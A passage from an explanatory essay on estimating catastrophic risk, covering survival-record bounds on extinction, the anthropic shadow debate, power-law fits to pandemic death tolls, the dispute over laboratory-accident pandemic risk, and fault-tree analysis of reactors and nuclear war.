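If *s*, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years, is one in ten, ln(1/*s*) is about 2.3, and dividing by 200,000 gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 87,000. If *s* is one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.8 and the yearly risk is about 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, these bounds amount to about 0.1% and 0.7%.

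The result depends on when the count begins. The figure of 200,000 years comes from fossils found in Ethiopia, but there are older candidates.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
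| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The choice of starting date is another case of the reference class problem. Every living species descends from an unbroken line of ancestors going back billions of years, so an earlier start always gives a tighter bound, but it also relies on ancestors who were less like us. The last row is also weaker because several species of *Homo* went extinct during the two million years that the genus survived. The 200,000-year figures are therefore safer to quote.

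Like the collider figures, these are bounds, not estimates. They also give the chance of surviving at a certain level of risk, and converting that into the probability that the risk is at that level requires a prior. If every value of *m* was considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the risk is above 1 in 87,000 is now 10%. Someone who was already convinced that the risk was high could reasonably assign a higher probability.

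### Checks against other species and known hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bound with the fossil record. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. Other estimates are several times lower. Among our closer relatives, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The extinction risks these figures imply are well within the bounds based on 200,000 years. The bound of 1 in 870,000 fits less well, since the highest mammal estimate exceeds it.

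They also looked at how often potentially catastrophic events occur. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions are much more common. By one estimate they occur once every 17,000 years, which is far more often than 1 in 87,000 a year. If each eruption had a good chance of killing everyone, humanity would probably not be here.

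The evidence suggests they are less deadly than that. Some researchers once thought that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, had almost wiped out humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes this unlikely. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

### The record since 1945

The same formula gives a much weaker bound for new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. A yearly extinction risk of 2.8% would still have left a one in ten chance of surviving that long, because 0.972⁸¹ ≈ 0.1. The record since 1945 therefore cannot rule out that level of risk, even at the looser standard, although it would give humanity only about a 6% chance of surviving the next hundred years. For a ten-year-old technology, the corresponding figure is 21% a year. Near misses can provide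 some of the information that survival alone does not.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Kennedy's guess and the assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. The record of human-made risks is too short to rule out a high risk, but that is not evidence that the risk is high.

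### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think the record of past catastrophes is biased because only survivors can examine it, and survivors will never find a catastrophe that killed all their ancestors. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect. A fishing net with six-inch holes has a similar bias. It catches only fish longer than six inches, so a catch without small fish is no evidence that the pond contains none.

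Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the region of history that this effect hides from us. They illustrate it with a single possible catastrophe, such as a huge eruption. Let *P* be the probability that it occurs in a given period and *Q* the probability that humanity survives if it does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past is

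*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, then among 1,000 planets like ours, eruptions occur on 500, and observers survive on 50 of those. Observers therefore remain on 550 planets, and they find traces of an eruption on only 50 of them, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly have killed us.

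They apply this to Hut and Rees's argument that particle colliders cannot destroy the vacuum because cosmic rays have not done so. They object that the vacuum's survival should not reassure us, because nobody could ever observe its destruction. They raise the same objection to the LHC safety review.

The shadow would matter most for hazards whose frequency researchers estimate from the Earth's own record, such as giant eruptions. Astronomers can count asteroids directly and watch for supernovae in other galaxies, and neither kind of evidence depends on our having survived. Ćirković and colleagues see a possible sign of the shadow in the absence of very large, recent craters among the Earth's known impact craters. But the same pattern would appear without any selection effect, because a rare, large impact is more likely to happen in a long stretch of time than in a short one.

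If the anthropic shadow is real, the future may also be more dangerous than it looks. *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) suggests that a sterilising catastrophe, such as runaway global warming, may be long overdue on Earth. A small human action could then trigger it, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon.

### Correcting the survival bound

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their own bound for the problem. They supposed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step takes a long time, anyone who studies humanity's survival record will find that it is long, however dangerous the world is.

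In the simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening every year. Even if it would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The bounds weaken so little because, in a very dangerous world, only people who reach the step early survive to reach it at all. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would do so after about 1,000 years, and those scientists would find a much shorter record of survival than ours.

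The correction fails if the step takes a fixed time. If no species could produce scientists in less than 200,000 years, every scientist would find a record at least that long, and its length would carry no information about the risk. In models where earlier success is possible but extraordinarily unlikely, the length carries almost no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such models implausible. To reconcile our record with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, we would have to accept that humanity survived against odds of less than one in a hundred million, while ruling out a comparable fluke in which people developed science early. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development was hardly fixed.

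### Using the Earth's formation date

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) looks for evidence that the selection effect could not distort. For most of the collider scenarios, other planets provide it, because we would still be here to notice if a black hole or strangelet had destroyed Neptune. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has been destroyed this way in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers also observe many stars more than 10 billion years old.

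This test does not work for vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead bounded its frequency using the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Suppose that vacuum decay strikes any given region once every τ years on average. The chance that the region is still intact after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/τ). A region must stay intact for longer to form a late planet than an early one, so if decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The time that observers take to evolve on a planet is unknown, but it doesn't affect this comparison because it reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

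Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a model of when habitable planets formed. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did. If it were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. They concluded that such catastrophes occur at most about once in a billion years. They then assumed that nature produces dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator does, which gave a bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators. They point out that none of this applies to nuclear weapons or engineered organisms, which have no natural counterpart.

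Adrian Kent, who also criticized the RHIC bounds, found a serious flaw in the first version of the argument. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) observed that the argument works only for catastrophes that would also stop planets from forming later. If asteroids were the danger, an old planet and a young one would have the same chance of surviving the time that life needs, because an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. The formation date would then provide no information about the risk. The revised version thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and uses the formation date only to constrain vacuum decay, where the argument holds.

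Kent also disputed how Tegmark and Bostrom extended their bound to accelerators. He argued that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven report showed only that natural collisions were ten times as frequent as artificial ones, which would weaken the accelerator bound from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. He also rejected their description of 10⁻¹² as "reassuringly small", because it is a thousand times the ceiling of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year that he had derived from official policy on radiation hazards.

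### Does the shadow exist?

The strongest published criticism denies that there is any bias to correct. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. Survivors do tend to find too few eruptions in their past, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

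Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 quiet planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10%, and 1,000 violent ones, where it is 50%. As before, observers survive one eruption in ten.

| What happened | Quiet planets | Violent planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 900 | 500 |
| An eruption, with survivors | 10 | 50 |
| An eruption, without survivors | 90 | 450 |

On the violent planets, only 50 of the 550 surviving populations find an eruption in their past, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the survivors do not know which kind of planet they live on. Of the 60 surviving populations that find an eruption, 50 are on violent planets, or five in six. A space traveller who could detect every eruption, including the fatal ones, would find the same proportion, since 500 of the 600 planets with an eruption are violent. The survivors can therefore take their record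 at face value. The records on violent planets are misleadingly quiet, but fewer populations survive there to read them.

The fishing net analogy is poor for the same reason. Thomas supposes that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so its large holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Likewise, humanity's existence after so long is evidence about how dangerous its planet is, and the shadow argument omits that evidence.

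This reply assumes that we can treat our own existence as evidence, which was also in dispute in the doomsday argument. In the table, both kinds of planet exist. Suppose instead that either all planets are quiet or all are violent, and we do not know which. Some planets would have observers in either case, so a defender of the shadow could say that our existence is not evidence that all planets are quiet.

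Thomas answers by comparing Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, a Martian whose existence never depended on the Earth's volcanoes. Jill can clearly use the Earth's long survival as evidence that its eruptions are rare or mild. Jack knows everything Jill knows about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

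This argument seems convincing for hazards confined to the Earth. A patient who wakes up after an operation could not have observed the alternative, but waking up is still good evidence that the operation does not kill nearly everyone. The case is less clear for vacuum decay, which would destroy Mars too, so no one like Jill could observe from safety. Thomas's general principle would still apply, but its most persuasive example could no longer be used to convince people who doubt it.

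The dispute makes little difference to the numbers. Thomas shows that a calculation using all the evidence removes the need for Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction and leaves their original bound intact, even if the step to science takes a fixed time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves put any plausible correction at less than a factor of two. For vacuum decay, Thomas uses only the fact that it has not happened here in 13.7 billion years. This gives a minimum average interval of 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, compared with the 2.5 billion that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained by a more complicated method.

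### Has the risk stayed constant?

A more practical difficulty with the survival bound is that it assumes *m* never changes. If the risk varied, the formula still limits its average over the whole period, but a recent change barely affects an average over 200,000 years. Suppose that the yearly risk from some natural hazard rose to 1 in 1,000 three hundred years ago. Humanity would have had a 74% chance of surviving those three centuries, so its survival would be very weak evidence against such a rise.

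Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their bound to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. For other risks, they suggest using the bound to work out how large an increase a claim implies. The annual risk of a natural disease wiping out humanity was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 in the past, so anyone who claims it is now 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous. This is a useful check on extreme claims, though modern travel might well have multiplied some risks by that much.

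Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, argues that the ancient record is a poor guide because people today are vulnerable to the same hazards in different ways than their Palaeolithic ancestors were. A solar storm strong enough to disable power grids would not have harmed hunter-gatherers. A nuclear power might mistake the impact of a small asteroid, which was once only a local disaster, for an attack. Hunter-gatherers also had no harvests or supply chains to lose.

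Other changes have made humanity less vulnerable. Humans are now far more numerous and live in more places, and they can store food, develop vaccines and track asteroids. These advantages may well outweigh the new weaknesses when the risk is extinction, because a catastrophe would have to kill people everywhere, including those who depend least on power grids and trade. Baum does not quantify the risks and claims only that they may be larger than earlier work suggested.

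His objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation, because civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. Over that period, the formula gives a one in ten chance of survival even with a yearly risk of global collapse as high as 1 in 4,300, or about 2.3% per century. That is twenty times the corresponding bound for extinction. Even 10,000 years overstates the relevant record, because Bronze Age civilisations did not depend on electricity or global trade. Industrial society has existed for only a few centuries, so its record is nearly as short as that of nuclear weapons.

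The bound on natural extinction is not a bound on natural existential risk, because existential risk also includes a collapse without recovery. To derive one from the other, we would need to know how often a collapse leads to extinction or becomes permanent. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to separate existential catastrophes neatly from lesser ones. We cannot gain that understanding from the 200,000-year survival of small bands of hunter-gatherers.

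## Epidemiology: estimating the worst pandemics from smaller ones

Although humanity's survival limits how high the risk of extinction could plausibly be, it is little help in estimating the risk of disasters that would kill much but not all of humanity. No pandemic has killed a billion people, but dozens have killed thousands or millions, and statisticians can use the death tolls of these smaller pandemics to estimate how likely a much larger one is.

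### Extending the curve

An analyst lists the recorded pandemics, works out what share exceeded each size, and fits a curve to the results. Extending the curve past the largest recorded pandemic gives a probability for one larger than any on record. That probability depends on how quickly the curve falls in its tail, the part that covers the largest pandemics.

Suppose that epidemics with more than a million deaths killed two million people on average. If their sizes followed an exponential distribution, every additional million deaths would divide the probability by about 2.7, and the chance that such an epidemic would exceed a billion deaths would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. In a fat-tailed distribution, by contrast, extreme events are common enough to dominate the total harm. The usual example is a power law, in which

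P(size > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^α for any *x* above *u*.

Here *u* is the size at which the tail begins and α is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability by 10^α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average recorded size tends to keep growing as the record gets longer. Beard and colleagues cite one estimate that assumes an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics, and others that assume power laws for biological attacks and solar flares.

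The following figures are purely illustrative. They give the chance that an event already known to exceed one million deaths will exceed one billion.

| Tail exponent | Chance of exceeding one billion deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so a researcher needs to know the exponent quite precisely to extend the curve this far.

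### Deaths per epidemic

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounted for nearly two-fifths of all the deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb first checked whether the mean death toll was finite. If it is, the largest epidemic's share of all deaths should shrink towards zero as the list grows, but it did not. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula that turns into a power law at large values, to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and obtained a tail exponent of about 0.62. To test the result, they altered every death toll at random by up to 20%, and separately removed up to seven epidemics at a time. In 10,000 trials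 of each kind, the fitted exponent was consistently below 1. They conclude that governments should plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they decide how high to build dykes, rather than rely on the average outcome of an epidemic model.

The main estimate is less precise than these trials suggest. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the inverse of the exponent at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way correspond to exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, a wider range than the illustrative table covers.

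### Deaths per year

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) defined an epidemic's intensity as the number of deaths divided by its duration and by the world population. They collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them, and left out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end. The intensities fitted a generalised Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 0.71.

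Marani and colleagues assumed that this curve had stayed the same for four centuries, but they let the rate of new epidemics vary, since it had changed ninefold. The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their record, killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. Their curve implies that about 1 epidemic in 280 is at least that intense. At the rate of new epidemics around 1918, the world could expect one of that intensity or greater every 91 years. At the lower rate of 2000–2019, the interval is 400 years, though it would fall to 127 if new diseases emerged three times as often.

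For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, they estimated an interval of 59 years. If governments had done nothing and eight times as many people had died, the interval would be 209 years, which means a 38% chance of seeing such an epidemic in a hundred-year life. Duke-NUS's press release *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* mixed up the two cases, giving 38% as the chance that someone born in 2000 would already have lived through a pandemic like COVID-19.

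Cirillo and Taleb estimate how bad an epidemic might become once it has passed 200,000 deaths, but not how often epidemics reach that size. Marani and colleagues give yearly probabilities, but for intensity, not total deaths. The plague pandemic that began in 1855 killed about a third as many people as the 1918 influenza in Cirillo and Taleb's list, but over a century, so its deaths per year were less than a hundredth as high. Multiplying Marani and colleagues' rate by Cirillo and Taleb's tail would not give the yearly chance of a billion deaths, because the two lists use different definitions of an epidemic.

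In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to more extreme pandemics. Assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive, they estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population now occurs at average intervals of less than 12,000 years. This figure is not in the journal article. To kill half of humanity in a year, a disease would have to be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, so the estimate depends entirely on the curve having the same shape far beyond the data.

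### Why the record cannot settle the exponent

Cirillo and Taleb's list contains 18 epidemics with at least a million deaths, none of which exceeded a billion. The chance of that would be 56% if the exponent were 0.5 and over 99.9% if it were 1.5, so it is unsurprising either way. Researchers must therefore infer the exponent from smaller epidemics, assuming that one power law covers both smaller and larger ones.

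*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) tested that assumption on the same 72 epidemics and found that the exponent depends on the cut-off. The exponent is 0.34 for a tail that starts at 33,000 deaths, and it rises with the cut-off. This would be expected if the true distribution were lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can look much like a power law over a limited range, but it falls faster at the extreme and has a finite mean. Corral found that it fitted all 72 epidemics, while a power law fitted as well only for the 21 largest. When Corral generated artificial records from the lognormal distribution, Cirillo and Taleb's tests could not distinguish them from the real record.

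Records from other periods give different exponents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examined outbreaks from 1960 to 2015 and found an exponent of 1.05 for those with more than 300 deaths. The next table uses each of these curves to answer the earlier question, treating the fitted tails as pure power laws.

| Curve | Exponent | Chance that an epidemic above one million deaths exceeds one billion |
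|---|---|---|
| Corral, power law from 33,000 deaths | 0.34 | 9% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, from 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 1.4% |
| Corral, lognormal | none | 1.2% |
| Outbreaks of 1960–2015 | 1.05 | 0.07% |

The lognormal curve and Cirillo and Taleb's power law give nearly the same estimate at a billion deaths, although the lognormal has a finite mean and the power law does not. The choice of cut-off and period affects the estimate much more than the choice of curve.

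The historical record also has large gaps. The list contains only the Black Death between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485, but about one epidemic every two years after 2000. Cirillo and Taleb ran trials in which they removed epidemics at random, but these cannot correct for the gaps, because the missing epidemics are not a random sample. Corral repeated the analysis for 1485–2000, when the record is more even, and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the record of smaller outbreaks may be incomplete for that period too.

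### A finite population and a changing world

A power law gives some probability to epidemics that kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by transforming the death tolls so that the world population corresponds to infinity, fitting the tail, and then transforming the result back. The transformation barely changes the recorded tolls. Even the Black Death's rises only from 137.5 million to about 138.7 million.

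However, the transformation has a large effect at the far end of the curve. Corral (2024) showed in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that it moves nearly all the probability that the power law gives to death tolls above the total population to tolls just below it. With an exponent of 0.62, about 1 in 700 epidemics above 200,000 deaths would then kill almost everyone. This figure comes from the choice of formula, not from evidence about disease. Corral tried other, equally arbitrary ways of ending the curve. The average death toll for epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 30 million, and the recorded epidemics cannot show which ending is right.

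This is a serious problem for people studying existential risk, because the formula determines the answer in the part of the curve they care about most. Measuring intensity avoids the population limit, since a disease that killed everyone in six months would have an intensity of 2,000 deaths per thousand people per year, and a faster disease would have a higher one. But the result still depends on the choice of curve. A commenter on *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that a power law with a cut-off at the top also fitted Marani and colleagues' data and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events.

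Extending the curve also assumes that the same mechanisms operate in epidemics of every size. Some of the epidemics in these records spread through fleas or dirty water, and most struck people who had no effective treatment. Vaccines and antibiotics may now stop many outbreaks early, while air travel can spread others faster. To kill everyone, a disease would also have to reach isolated communities and overcome any natural resistance, and no recorded epidemic shows how often that might happen. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics after 1945 because treatment had changed the process, but then used the older curve to estimate present risk, so their figures are best read as estimates for a world without modern medicine. Manheim (2018) argues in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record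 suggests.

An alternative is to simulate the mechanisms that drive epidemics. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues did this in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* to estimate future deaths from respiratory diseases and viral haemorrhagic fevers. A simulation can include a new vaccine or a denser flight network, which a curve fitted to old death tolls cannot. Cirillo and Taleb object that small errors in a simulation's inputs compound, so its average result may give false reassurance about the extremes. The objection has merit, but their own method is similarly sensitive to small errors in the exponent.

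### The dispute over laboratory accidents

Researchers have no agreed record of past pandemics caused by laboratory research to extrapolate from. Some suspect that an influenza epidemic in 1977 began with a laboratory accident, but others dispute this. Researchers have therefore relied on the toy model that multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it spreads widely.

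Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used this model in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, which supported a pause in US funding for certain influenza and coronavirus experiments. American records for 2004–2010 showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, the chance that such an infection spreads widely ranges from 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. In an erratum, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic could kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people.

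Fouchier, who ran such experiments at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He changed the inputs to reflect his laboratory's precautions and concluded that an accident there would lead to onward transmission less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table converts Fouchier's figures to laboratory-years, with ten workers per laboratory, and shows where the difference comes from.

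| Step | Fouchier's adjustment | Reduction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Counts viral infections only, and counts by worker | 14 times |
| Infection | Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, and trained staff working in pairs | 10 times |
| Infection | Vaccination | 3 times |
| Infection | Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 times |
| Spread | Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times |
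| Spread | Quarantine after exposure | 100 times |
| Spread | The viruses spread less easily than pandemic influenza | 2 times |

Fouchier estimated that the infection step was about 2,000 times less likely than Lipsitch and Inglesby had, and the spread step 20,000 times less likely. He had trial results for vaccines and drugs, but he said that nobody had measured the effect of the individual laboratory precautions and that he was assuming a factor of ten. He estimated the effect of quarantine by comparing an isolated worker with an adult who meets about 100 people in five days.

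Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every adjustment in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. They called the tenfold reduction for precautions and the hundredfold reduction for quarantine arbitrary. They thought a factor of five to eight was more realistic for reduced shedding, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, since many of the workers in the data behind the 0.2% figure had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

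They were also right about the absence of viral infections. If an event has not occurred in *n* laboratory-years, the data are compatible with any rate up to about 3/*n* per laboratory-year, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events. This is the same formula as the survival bound. For 2,044 laboratory-years the limit is 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

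More seriously, several of Fouchier's safeguards could fail together, because drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the overall chance of spread only about ninefold, even if it worked as well as Fouchier assumed in the other nine cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff wrongly believed that dangerous material was safe and sent it from a secure laboratory to another, where the first laboratory's precautions could not protect people.

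Fouchier's figure also illustrates Ord and colleagues' point about very small probabilities. If there were a one in a thousand chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate was correct, the yearly risk would be at least 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. But Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that their range may be too high for a laboratory with unusually strict precautions.

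The difference matters for policy. Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. But at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, 30 laboratories would together cause pandemics about as often as nature does. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance of at least one infection in 30 laboratories over a period that works out to ten years, and got 45% using the rate from the American records and 0.03% using Fouchier's rate.

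Later work has not removed the uncertainty. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* started with a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly probability that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic, taken from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. In 2025 Blacksell and other researchers reported that accidental escapes from laboratories still cause outbreaks, but that alone does not give a rate for the experiments in dispute.

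A defender of such simple models can reply that the calculation made the argument more precise. Lipsitch and Inglesby invited others to challenge their numbers, and Fouchier did. Readers can now see that three of his adjustments, for laboratory precautions, shedding and quarantine, together account for a factor of 100,000. Researchers could investigate some of these, for instance by testing laboratory workers' blood for unreported infections. This seems an advantage over two experts merely calling the risk "serious" and "negligible". But a two-step model can only reveal disagreements about those two steps. It has no separate place for a mislabelled sample that leaves the building, and an analyst who wanted to include such routes would need something closer to a fault tree.

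## Reliability engineering: the probability of nuclear war

Engineers often have to judge the safety of a machine that has never had the accident they fear. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability and harm of each. A full assessment can include every route to disaster that anyone has thought of, unlike the two-step model of laboratory accidents. The method became prominent through nuclear power, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear war and advanced AI.

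### The Reactor Safety Study

Most later work follows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400. About 50 commercial reactors of the relevant kind were running in the United States at the time. No core had melted in some 200 reactor-years of operation, so the risk could not be estimated by counting past accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed working from the failure rates of components instead (Nuclear News, 2021). The study took three years and cost about four million dollars.

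Its main tool was the fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of smaller failures. The analyst writes the accident at the top, asks what could directly cause it, asks the same about each cause, and stops at parts whose failure rates are known. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities approximately add if they are small.

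Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years (an invented figure) and has one emergency system, made up of a pump and a valve.

- Emergency cooling fails if the pump does not start (1 in 100) *or* the valve sticks (1 in 200): 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015.
- The core overheats if normal cooling fails *and* emergency cooling fails: 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015 a year, or once in about 670 years.

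Engineers can calculate this figure without ever having seen a core overheat. The tree also shows where to spend money, since a perfect pump would remove two-thirds of the risk and a perfect valve only one-third. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which work forward from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safeguard works.

The team concluded that with 100 reactors, an average American's chance of being killed soon after a reactor accident would be 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for road accidents. They thought their accident probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of about five.

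### Shared causes

Multiplying at an "and" gate is only correct if the failures are independent. Take two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands. If they are independent, both fail once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures have a common cause that disables both, such as a fire or a mistake by the same maintenance crew. The common cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009. The chance that both fail is about

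0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or once in about 900 demands, which is eleven times as often. A third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. With full independence, it would reduce the chance of total failure to one in a million, but with the common cause it stays at about one in 1,000.

Common-cause failures were one reason a review of the study was so critical. In 1977 the Commission appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) said they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the error bounds were "greatly understated". Besides the problems with common-cause failures, they found too little data and some plainly wrong statistics. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents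 started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed.

Other errors made the estimated risk too high. Rasmussen's team had not accounted for people's ability to improvise during an accident, as operators did after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were 13 times too small.

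Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered the method sound, although one member doubted that it could ever show with much confidence that a meltdown was very unlikely. They noted that no tree can be mathematically complete, so an analyst must give good reasons to think the omitted routes are minor. They advised against using the method to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data, but said it could still map how accidents unfold and sometimes set bounds.

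The study had already been useful in this way by identifying small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The reviewers complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not yet reflect these findings. Six months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

### From a crisis to a nuclear war

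In 2008, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba, and split it into four steps. His *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for students, explains how he chose each number.

| Step | Estimate | Reason |
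|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did, in 1962 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Participants' recollections of 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

The other two events were President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Multiplying the estimates for the four steps gives a yearly probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5%. A modern reactor is supposed to have at most a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year, so Hellman compared the risk to living beside 200 to 5,000 reactors.

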